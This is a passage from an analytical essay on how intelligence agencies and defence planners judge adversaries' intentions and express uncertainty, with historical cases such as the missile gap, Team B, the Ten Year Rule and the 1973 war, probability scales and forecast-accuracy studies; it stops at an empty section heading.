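The Reagan case is the best test of costly signals, because Mikhail Gorbachev sent so many. He accepted larger cuts in medium-range missiles than the Americans did, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections at home. By mid-1988 Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, had concluded that Soviet intentions had changed. Reagan also gave great weight to his four summit meetings with Gorbachev, whom he came to regard as a friend. Caspar Weinberger, his former Secretary of Defense, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims. The agencies did not begin to revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack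 on Western Europe.

Personal impressions could also be disastrously wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that Hitler seemed to be a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his ministers gave more weight to Hitler's record of broken promises. Chamberlain gave up his view only when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia the following March.

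Yarhi-Milo found strong support for her own thesis and mixed support for the other two. The part of her thesis about leaders is hard to refute, because almost any judgment fits a theory that leaders attend to what they find credible. She concedes that the theory cannot predict when someone will change their mind. The part about agencies is better supported, because the agencies' estimates could easily have contradicted it. All three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, and she did not try to establish whose judgments were correct.

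Even perfectly rational observers would have disagreed somewhat. In the invented example, someone who started at 0.90 would still be at 0.64 after the force cut. Weinberger did not change his view at all, which makes sense only if he thought a hostile Soviet Union was as likely to make these concessions as a peaceful one. Planners risk being misled if they rely on one kind of evidence. The agencies relied on their inventories and recognised the Soviet change about a year later than Reagan, while Chamberlain trusted Hitler because he relied on his impressions of him.

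### Can great powers ever be confident?

Sebastian Rosato believes better use of the evidence would not solve the problem. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), he argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He summarises the argument in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they have good reasons to keep them secret. Outsiders therefore have to infer the plans, and Rosato rejects each of the usual methods.

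He argues that a state's type of regime reveals little about its intentions. Historians still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination, even with the archives open. And a state that only wants security may decide to get it by destroying a rival. He also thinks voters can't restrain democratic leaders, because those leaders can easily shape public opinion.

On behaviour, he argues that great powers rarely disarm enough to prove anything about their intentions. He adds that delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and that international institutions seldom punish powerful members. Past conduct is a guide only if the same leader still has the same goals in the same circumstances. Even an accurate judgment may become outdated, because leaders and their plans change.

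*Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) extends the argument to supposedly trusting relationships, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the two superpowers from 1985 to 1990. It maintains that all of these governments remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security as a result. Reagan did come to trust Soviet intentions, which counts against this claim, but the intelligence agencies' continued suspicion fits it well.

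Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016), in *Correspondence*, disputed Rosato's article in the same journal. As Yarhi-Milo describes it, Charles Glaser's earlier work supports the view that a verified agreement to limit offensive weapons can reveal peaceful motives if each side can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Andrew Kydd has argued that leaders can give themselves more to lose from aggression by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology. Others argue that democratic institutions restrain leaders and let outsiders watch them decide. Mark Haas, who also replied to Rosato, found that greater tolerance and respect for human rights did not convince most American leaders of Gorbachev's liberalism. They believed in it only after he proposed major democratic changes to Soviet institutions.

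Much of the dispute depends on the standard of proof. Rosato asks whether great powers can be *confident* of each other's intentions. Usually they cannot, but a planner can act without being confident. If the estimated probability of hostility falls from 0.30 to 0.08, a real chance remains, but the fall would still justify a different budget. Disarmament can also be informative even though, as Rosato observes, great powers rarely disarm. A gesture that hostile states almost never make is good evidence of benign intentions when a state does make it, as Gorbachev did several times.

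Rosato is more persuasive about combining clues. In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of the book, he challenges the argument that several weak signs can add up to a dependable one. Suppose that limited adversaries are twice as likely as hostile ones to produce each of three peaceful signs. If the signs are independent, seeing all three lowers the probability of hostility from 0.30 to 0.05. But if all three come from one decision to look peaceful, they count as one sign, and the probability falls only to 0.18.

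His strongest argument is that intentions can change. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an adversary has a 0.08 probability of being hostile today, and that each year a government with limited aims has a 5 percent chance of turning hostile. If no hostile government ever softens, the probability reaches 0.21 after three years and 0.45 after ten. A country that can rebuild its forces in three years can therefore safely rely on today's estimate for longer than one that needs ten.

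Planners who accept Rosato's view would stop basing the size of their forces on what they believe the adversary wants. They would treat any adverse shift in military power as dangerous and strengthen their own forces and alliances, even though Rosato expects this to lead to arms races and crises. Planners who side with Glaser and Kydd would keep updating their estimate of the adversary's intentions, look for acts that a hostile government would avoid, and sometimes propose such acts themselves, because a settlement might cost less than permanent preparation. The evidence seems to support Glaser and Kydd when planners are judging intentions over the next few years, but Rosato when they are judging them over the decades a warship stays in service.

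### Taking leaders at their word

The theory of costly signals gives planners little reason to listen to speeches, but Bick and Potter (2026) argue in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, an article in War on the Rocks, that American analysts discount what leaders say too much. Vladimir Putin described his grievances in a speech in Munich in 2007, and in a long essay in the summer of 2021 he denied that Ukrainians were a separate people. The essay alarmed analysts but did not convince them that an invasion was imminent. American officials also did not expect Russian forces to intervene directly in Syria in 2015, although Russian officials had repeatedly called the Syrian government's survival essential. Bick and Potter think such statements now deserve more weight because fewer institutions restrain leaders, and because what leaders say in public increasingly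 commits them to domestic audiences and to the elites whose support they need.

Leaders still have strong reasons to bluff, as Bick and Potter acknowledge. Putin assured Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea, and days before the 2022 invasion he told the German chancellor that he would pull troops back. Bick and Potter therefore recommend trusting consistent statements about long-term aims much more than statements about timing or means. The 1930s offer some support. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to revise the borders of Eastern Europe. He based this partly on Hitler's writings and on what Germans were saying to one another in speeches and broadcasts. Chamberlain relied on what Hitler told him in private. None of these statements bound Hitler to act on them, but he had much more reason to deceive Chamberlain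 than to deceive his own followers.

An analyst can apply this more widely by asking which lie would help the speaker. A leader bargaining over territory gains by exaggerating how much he wants it, so the analyst should discount his threats. The analyst should also discount promises from a leader who is trying to avoid opposition while his country grows stronger, because that leader gains by sounding moderate. A statement that goes against the speaker's interest is better evidence than these threats or promises.

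Bick and Potter support giving statements more weight mostly with cases in which leaders did roughly what they had said they would do. To know how much a threat should change an estimate, an analyst also needs to know how often leaders make similar threats without acting on them, and Bick and Potter do not provide a count. There is also some tension in their reasoning about commitments. If personal rulers face fewer constraints at home, fewer people can punish them for backing down, so their threats bind them less.

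Analysts who take an adversary's statements seriously can still disagree about what they mean. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, studied 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and concluded that China's aims were clear, lasting and limited to its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. Bick and Potter found expansive claims to the South China Sea in official statements, and noted that Xi treats unification with Taiwan as inseparable from national rejuvenation. The two accounts overlap more than their conclusions suggest, since whether a claim to Taiwan looks limited may depend on whether the reader accepts it as a matter of Chinese sovereignty.

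Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter essay that defends using official statements to infer China's intentions, suggests checking whether officials repeat their peaceful claims at home and whether military posture fits them. In *Correspondence*, a set of letters by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that counting mentions of the United States misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. The letters also include the argument that Beijing has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, as its clashes with neighbours show, even if its goals have not changed. If so, a planner could read Xi's speeches correctly and still misjudge how much risk he would accept to take Taiwan.

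## How should an estimate state what it does not know?

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies judged in NIE 29-51 that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had overseen the text. As he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he answered that his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

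A planner might respond to a 20 percent chance of invasion with a contingency plan and to an 80 percent chance by sending arms at once. The Board had approved a sentence that supported either response. Even after Kent's discovery, the agencies' *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (4 May 1951) repeated that an attack was "a serious possibility". No attack came, but that doesn't show which member was right, since even the most pessimistic had left a one-in-five chance that none would.

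Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary of probability. They began with eleven phrases, decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and settled on five, centred on 93, 75, 50, 30 and 7 percent. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifiers in front of it. According to Kehm, Army doctrine similarly told intelligence officers to attach relative probabilities to enemy capabilities only where they had evidence for those probabilities.

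Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted an agreed vocabulary. They liked phrases such as "may well" because they hinted at odds without stating them, and they pointed out that many readers were poets too and wouldn't notice the precision anyway. Kent gave up on getting the vocabulary agreed. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) examined 50 words used to express probability in the key judgments of NIEs from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", with over 700 uses.

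### The official scales

The American and British governments now both have a scale of the kind Kent wanted. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale, called the Probability Yardstick, is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts.

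| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance or odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
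| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The American and British scales are similar enough to cause confusion. A 40 percent chance of an attack is "unlikely" on the American scale and "a realistic possibility" on the British one, which also has no term for exactly 50 percent.

Neither scale seems to have changed since publication. Later technical amendments to the American directive dealt with an ombuds office and annual training, and the Federation of American Scientists' list of directives still gave the 2015 date in July 2026. PHIA had recorded no update to its guidance by June 2026.

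A scale helps only if readers know it and use it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey on words for likelihood, which found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents and much disagreement on the rest. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

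People may also read their own opinions into a vague text. Researchers comparing US intelligence reports with a prediction market asked readers to estimate the probabilities the reports implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that work, points out that these estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts.

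### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true or an event will happen. Confidence describes how sound the basis for a judgment of likelihood is. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example that most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a government might also give a 50 percent chance that it will attack its neighbour, but with low confidence, because one good report could move the figure to 10 or 90 percent.

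If a planner must decide today and can't revise the decision, a 50 percent estimate held with low confidence carries the same weight as one held with high confidence. Confidence matters when the planner can wait, collect more intelligence or choose a measure that is easy to reverse. Low confidence is a reason to do so if new information is likely to arrive in time.

PHIA rates confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts still confuse the two. In 2017 American agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It included a scale of probability terms, but as Friedman and colleagues observe, the key judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high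 confidence" that Vladimir Putin had been trying to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could tell that the agencies disagreed, but not how likely each agency thought the claim was.

### Describing uncertainty instead of removing it

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) argue that the problem lies in analysts' methods, not only in their wording. They drew on 379 declassified NIEs from 1964 to 1994 and on training texts, and concluded that standard methods push analysts to eliminate uncertainty by finding the one right answer. They want analysts to assess uncertainty instead, by setting out the possible outcomes with the likelihood and consequences of each. On this view, an analyst who sees more possibilities after learning something new has not necessarily done worse.

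Scoring analysts by their "batting average", the share of their predictions that come true, rewards them for hiding their doubts. Suppose that in spring 2012 an analyst thought Bashar al-Assad had a 60 percent chance of staying in power in Syria for the rest of the year. If she simply predicted that he would stay, her expected score would be 0.6. If she instead reported a 60 percent chance that he would stay and a 40 percent chance that he would not, and earned 0.6 or 0.4 points depending on which happened, her expected score would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

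The Brier score, which researchers use to grade forecasts, removes this incentive. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the analyst reported 60 percent, her expected score would be 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, compared with 0.40 for predicting with certainty that Assad would stay.

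Looking for the right answer also leads analysts to neglect unlikely disasters. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite a textbook method in which analysts rank hypotheses by credibility and select the top ones for attention. An analyst who gave a surprise attack a 10 percent chance might drop it from the paper, although a planner would probably want to read about it first.

### Dissents and red teams

When agencies disagree, drafters can look for wording that everyone will accept, as the Board did in 1951, or record the disagreement. ODNI tells analysts to alert readers to significant differences between agencies, and PHIA (2025) asks for the same when departments cannot agree. A recorded dissent can still be easy to overlook. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, for example, a two-paragraph box of doubts followed 42 paragraphs supporting the main judgment.

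Analysts also have to be willing to dissent, and agencies have to work on the same paper. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching American analysts to keep quiet. Officials quoted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* said the CIA stopped co-writing assessments in 2025 with the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI group that produces joint estimates. One official said co-writing had since resumed on some papers, and a CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully".

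A red team is a group assigned to argue against the prevailing view or to reason as the adversary would. It can raise objections that nobody in the drafting office would have raised, but whoever picks its members can largely determine what it finds. Critics made this complaint about Team B, a panel of outsiders who reviewed estimates of Soviet strategy in 1976.

### Testing hypotheses against each other

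Many analysts learn a method called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). They list the possible explanations and the evidence, then judge how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They set aside evidence that fits all the explanations equally well and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it.

Suppose an adversary has massed troops on a neighbour's border, either to invade or only to frighten the neighbour into concessions. The percentages in this invented matrix show how often an adversary of each kind would produce the evidence. Ordinary analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) does not include them, but they let readers check the result with Bayes' rule.

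| Evidence | Plans to invade | Wants concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Troops near the border | Consistent (95%) | Consistent (90%) |
| Officials call it an exercise | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) |
| No field hospitals have moved forward | Inconsistent (20%) | Consistent (90%) |

The troops are the most alarming sign, but they hardly help to distinguish between the hypotheses. Only the missing hospitals do, and they are evidence against an invasion. The best argument for the method is that an analyst who had only collected signs of an invasion might never have noticed this.

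However, the matrix leaves out what the analyst believed before seeing the evidence. If the probability of a planned invasion was 0.30 at the start, the three pieces of evidence together lower it to 0.09. If it was 0.90, they lower it only to 0.68, and invasion is still the more likely explanation. ACH would favour concessions in both cases. Friedman and Zeckhauser also object to assuming that one of the competing possibilities must be correct. If the adversary's leaders have not decided what to do with the troops, neither column describes the situation.

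The result also depends on the assumption that an army planning to invade would bring hospitals forward. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they are taking for granted and ask what would follow if it were false. Here, an invader might leave the hospitals behind because it expects a very quick victory or wants to deceive observers. If 80 percent of invaders would do so, the evidence lowers the probability only from 0.30 to 0.29. ODNI requires analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on, explain what would follow if it were wrong, and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgment. But it is hard to tell whether a paper meets such standards. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises a study by Marcoci and colleagues, which found that single reviewers applied the American standards unreliably and that a dependable rating required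 at least three reviewers.

Sometimes a paper consists almost entirely of assumptions. Kent describes planners who demanded figures that nobody could estimate, such as how a foreign country would divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. His office supplied tables of figures but called them "intelligence assumptions for planning". In case someone separated the tables from the text, it overprinted them in red with a warning not to use them without the accompanying cautions.

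ACH and similar methods may look sensible without improving judgment. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that intelligence agencies adopted their training and judgment aids on the word of respected insiders, without systematically testing whether they worked. They suggest that some of the recommended practices could be making analysis worse, though they offer this as a set of hypotheses to test. If a method was adopted without testing, its popularity inside the agencies is poor evidence that it works.

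### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

Few agencies check their forecasts against what happened, but one Canadian unit did. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts working on the Middle East and Africa. The analysts rated the likelihood of each forecast event from 0 to 10 in internal drafts, though not in the finished reports. Experts from outside the unit then judged whether the events had occurred.

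In 94 percent of cases the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that did not. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, against about 20 percent for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock. But the analysts were too cautious, especially on difficult and important questions. On average their stated probabilities were 12.7 percentage points away from how often the events happened, and a formula that made the forecasts more extreme cut this to 4.2 points. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) again found good accuracy and too little confidence in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words.

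These results are encouraging, but they leave out some of the forecasts that planners need most. The first study excluded all conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), and estimates of an adversary's intentions often have to take that form. It also excluded about 16 percent of the unconditional forecasts because words like "could" and "might" were too vague to turn into numbers, and about 20 percent of the numerical ones because nobody could say clearly whether the event had happened. When Mandel and Barnes put each of the last two groups back in with neutral values, the average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097 and 0.090 respectively, which is still good.

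### Are numbers falsely precise?

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent could look more exact than it is. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, other than in the analyst's greater conviction.

If the finer distinctions were meaningless, rounding forecasts would not make them less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions about world politics, in tournaments between 2011 and 2015. They moved each forecast to the middle of its band and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. The table gives the average increase in error, with a separate column for "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of performers each year.

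| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven bands of the current US scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, as in "we assess" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were tiny to begin with. Most forecasters lose very little accuracy by using the current American scale, for example by writing "likely" instead of 63 percent, so the objection to numbers is about half right. Phrases like "we assess" and "high confidence" lose far more accuracy. The calculation assumes that readers know which band each word stands for, and Kennedy's reading of "a fair chance" suggests that the real losses are greater.

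This study did not assign some forecasters to use words and others to use numbers, so it was not a true experiment. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before a question closed, and the Canadian forecasts looked ahead about a year at most. Neither study can show that analysts can tell a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent one when forecasting what an adversary will want in ten years.

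## Have planners done better by assuming the worst?

Worst-case planning means preparing for an adversary's most damaging plausible intention or capability instead of the most likely one. Planners can do this even when they cannot tell how likely an attack is. American estimators in the early Cold War defended it as insurance that would at worst cost more than necessary.

The case for assuming the worst has some merit. Military forces take years to build, so a government that has armed too little may find out too late to catch up, while one that has armed too much can stop. Adversaries also hide their capabilities, so analysts may underestimate them. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 came earlier than expected, which seemed to confirm that most surprises would be bad ones.

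But this is an argument about what to prepare for, and estimators used it to decide what to report. Garthoff points out that nobody directly asked whether American policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That was a choice for policymakers, but analysts sometimes made it for them by leaning towards the worst plausible case. If planners then do the same, the government adds a safety margin twice. Suppose an analyst thinks an adversary has 200 missiles and reports 300 to be safe. If the planner adds another half, the government prepares for 450, although nobody has decided that it needs such a large margin.

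### The bomber gap and the missile gap

From 1955 to 1957 the US agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and the public became alarmed about a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. The agencies overestimated tankers by even more. Tankers would have let medium bombers refuel in the air and reach the United States. In 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet air force, which had no experience of aerial refuelling, to have 850 tankers by 1959, but it acquired about 70.

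The analysts had little evidence about Soviet aircraft production, so they worked from what they thought Soviet planners must need. They assumed a hostile power would prioritize striking the United States, as American planners prioritized striking the Soviet Union, and would therefore want a large intercontinental bomber fleet. By 1958, CIA analysts had lowered the projection, helped by U-2 spy plane photographs of aircraft factories.

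By then the agencies were worrying about missiles. Until March 1957 they expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, they changed the expected date to 1958 or 1959. The projection of up to 500 by mid-1961 followed in December.

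The agencies also disagreed about what missing evidence meant. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing its missile for a long period. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought its engineers had run into problems. Air Force intelligence thought the engineers had solved their problems and were already deploying the missile. The pause was consistent with both explanations, so each agency's projection depended largely on what it already believed about Soviet aims. The Air Force projected 1,450 missiles by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. Army and Navy intelligence gave much lower figures, which were more accurate.

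The inflated figures also affected judgments of Soviet intentions. In January 1961 the agencies wrote in an *Estimate of the World Situation*, since published by the State Department, that Soviet leaders believed they were in "a position of great strength". The agencies thought these leaders almost certainly felt able to challenge the United States frequently and vigorously. A month earlier, the Air Force had warned of a critical 24 months in which Moscow might press its advantage and offer Washington a choice between war and retreat. The Cuban missile crisis did come within that time, but Garthoff attributes it to Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and Moscow backed down.

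These estimates were not consistently pessimistic. The agencies overestimated the weapons that could reach America while underestimating those that could reach Europe. They expected Soviet medium jet bombers to level off at about 700 in 1958, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many. In 1960 they thought Moscow needed 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it built 709. Estimators admitted in 1963 that they had difficulty understanding why Moscow gave such priority to what they called peripheral areas. Soviet leaders did not see those areas as peripheral because American and NATO nuclear forces were nearby. A government in Bonn or Paris that relied on the American figures would have prepared for too small a threat.

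### How the corrections overshot

Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the agencies then began to underestimate how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would build. The table compares some of their projections with the numbers Garthoff gives as correct.

| Estimate issued | Projection for | Missiles projected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
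| June 1961 | Mid-1964 | Up to 400 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |

According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a historical commentary on these estimates, the agencies underestimated Soviet deployments in the 1960s by about as many missiles as they had overestimated them in the 1950s. The later errors were smaller as a percentage because the Soviet force had grown so much.

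Analysts now had good photographs of existing silos, and their figures for the next year or two were accurate. Longer projections still depended on an assumption about Soviet aims, and that assumption had changed. In the 1965 estimate, the agencies explicitly assumed that Moscow wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", for which a few hundred well-protected missiles would be enough. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter and had chosen more than 1,000. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, projected only 600 to 900 Soviet missiles for 1970.

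Leaning towards the worst case would have helped in these years, but it would have been hard to justify after the missile gap, when the same habit had just led the agencies into an embarrassing error. In a review of February 1976, the CIA acknowledged that its estimates of the mid and late 1960s had not conveyed how determined Moscow was to build up its forces. The experience of the 1960s then pushed the estimators back towards the worst case. According to a CIA review from April 1989, analysts used the rapid Soviet build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to future deployment, but the Soviet Union never built at that rate again.

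### Team B

By the mid-1970s some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the estimates were still too complacent. They proposed that outsiders who were more sceptical of Moscow should see the same secret information as the official estimators and write a competing estimate. William Colby, the head of the CIA, rejected the idea, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B, the group that examined Soviet objectives. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68.

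The exercise tested for error in only one direction. A CIA memorandum, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, says the exercise was meant to find out whether the data could reasonably support a *more threatening* view of Soviet aims. Nobody appointed a team to test a less threatening view. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

Team B had a fair point about past estimates. Its report, reprinted in part in *From the Archive* (2025), complained that certain flaws persisted even when the drafting teams changed. The CIA's own review, from the same year as Team B's report, had conceded much the same about the missile projections of the 1960s.

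Team B's forecasts were poor. Its 1976 report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, suggested that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. It also said that the needs of the civilian economy were not restraining Soviet strategic forces and were unlikely to. In 1982, CIA analysts concluded that Soviet defence spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, not the 4 to 5 percent they had previously estimated, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all. Ten years after the report, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

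Team B's estimates of Soviet weapons were also too high. It said the Soviet Union might build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The Los Angeles Times (1993) gives the actual figure as 235, and reports that government auditors later found the threat from Soviet air defences had been overestimated too. Garthoff, who plainly disliked the exercise, concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee was less critical: it considered outside review legitimate and thought some of the criticisms were valid, especially the technical ones.

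Team B made a more basic mistake in how it treated missing evidence. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and the team regarded this as ominous. Under Bayes' rule, if finding signs of such a programme would raise an analyst's estimate of the probability that one exists, finding none must lower it. The reduction may be very small if the programme would be easy to hide.

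The official estimators did not do well either. In its April 1989 review, the CIA found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overstated how quickly Moscow would modernise its intercontinental forces, even in the projections that assumed a low level of Soviet effort. In 1975 the agencies expected more than 90 percent of Soviet missiles and bombers to be replaced by 1985, but under 60 percent were. Of 17 weapon systems whose entry into service they had forecast since 1970, ten came later than forecast, six on time and one early. So the 1974 and 1975 estimates, which Team B attacked as complacent, already overstated the pace of modernisation.

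In the mid-1970s the agencies' projected ranges for the total number of Soviet warheads were correct, but only because two errors cancelled out, so the accurate totals are not evidence that the method worked. The analysts expected new missiles to arrive faster than they did, and they expected each submarine missile to carry about half as many warheads as it eventually did.

Errors could survive for years because each revision was small. In 1972 the agencies predicted a new Soviet heavy bomber for 1978, then kept pushing back the date until the bomber appeared in 1988. The CIA review recommended comparing each new projection with all those of the previous ten years, because a comparison with only the last year's would miss such a trend. It also recommended that analysts base their high and low projections on specific political or economic developments, not just on different levels of Soviet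 effort. The CIA's Soviet office had already tried something similar in 1986. MacEachin, who directed the office, recalls in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* that it tried to dissent from the projected forces because they would cost more than Gorbachev's economic plans allowed.

### Assuming the best

Governments have also planned on the assumption that an adversary would not fight. In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed services to budget as if the British Empire would not fight a great war in the next ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded his colleagues to renew this Ten Year Rule automatically, so that the ten years were always counted from the current day.

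The rule's assumption was correct for the first ten years, since Britain did not enter a great war until September 1939. The rule also saved money that Britain would otherwise have spent on aircraft and tanks that were obsolete by the time it needed them. After September 1929 war was less than ten years away, so the assumption was false, but nothing happened that month to show it. By then the rule renewed itself, so the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to change it.

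The rule also made warnings easier to dismiss. The Admiralty had wanted to prepare for a war with Japan, but Churchill told the prime minister in 1924 that he did not see the slightest chance of one in their lifetime. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the Chiefs of Staff pressed for an end to the rule, and the Cabinet dropped it in March 1932. War came seven and a half years later, sooner than the ten years the rule had assumed. The country was in the Depression, and ministers made clear that dropping the rule did not justify more spending. Serious rearmament began only in the mid-1930s, after much of the arms industry had withered. The rule was only partly to blame for Britain's weakness, since a government short of money would probably have spent little on defence anyway.

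Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this "the conception". It rested on good secret information about what President Anwar Sadat had thought he needed. But in late 1972 Sadat reduced his aims and decided to fight a limited war, which he could do with the weapons he had. His troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, which did not require control of the air over Israel.

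Israel received many warnings before the attack on 6 October 1973. King Hussein of Jordan warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, in late September. On 1 October a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the Egyptian exercise along the canal might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass the paper on. The Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. On 5 October military intelligence still explained the troops as an exercise and thought war was unlikely. That night an Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Military intelligence changed its assessment only after this warning.

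Israel had tried the more cautious policy a few months earlier. In the spring of 1973 its army went on alert and called up some reserves, at considerable expense, against the advice of the head of military intelligence, who did not expect a war. No war came, which raised his standing and made another expensive alert harder to justify in the autumn. The comparison between worst-case planning and insurance leaves out this effect, since a householder who goes a few months without a fire is no less willing to renew the policy.

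American agencies made a similar error about Cuba in 1962, when they unanimously judged that the Soviet Union probably would not put long-range missiles there. But they kept flying U-2s over the island and found the missiles before the Soviets had finished installing them. The wrong estimate did less harm because the government kept checking what the adversary could do. Israeli analysts also watched the Egyptian build-up closely, but they already had an explanation for it.

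### When only half the estimate is right

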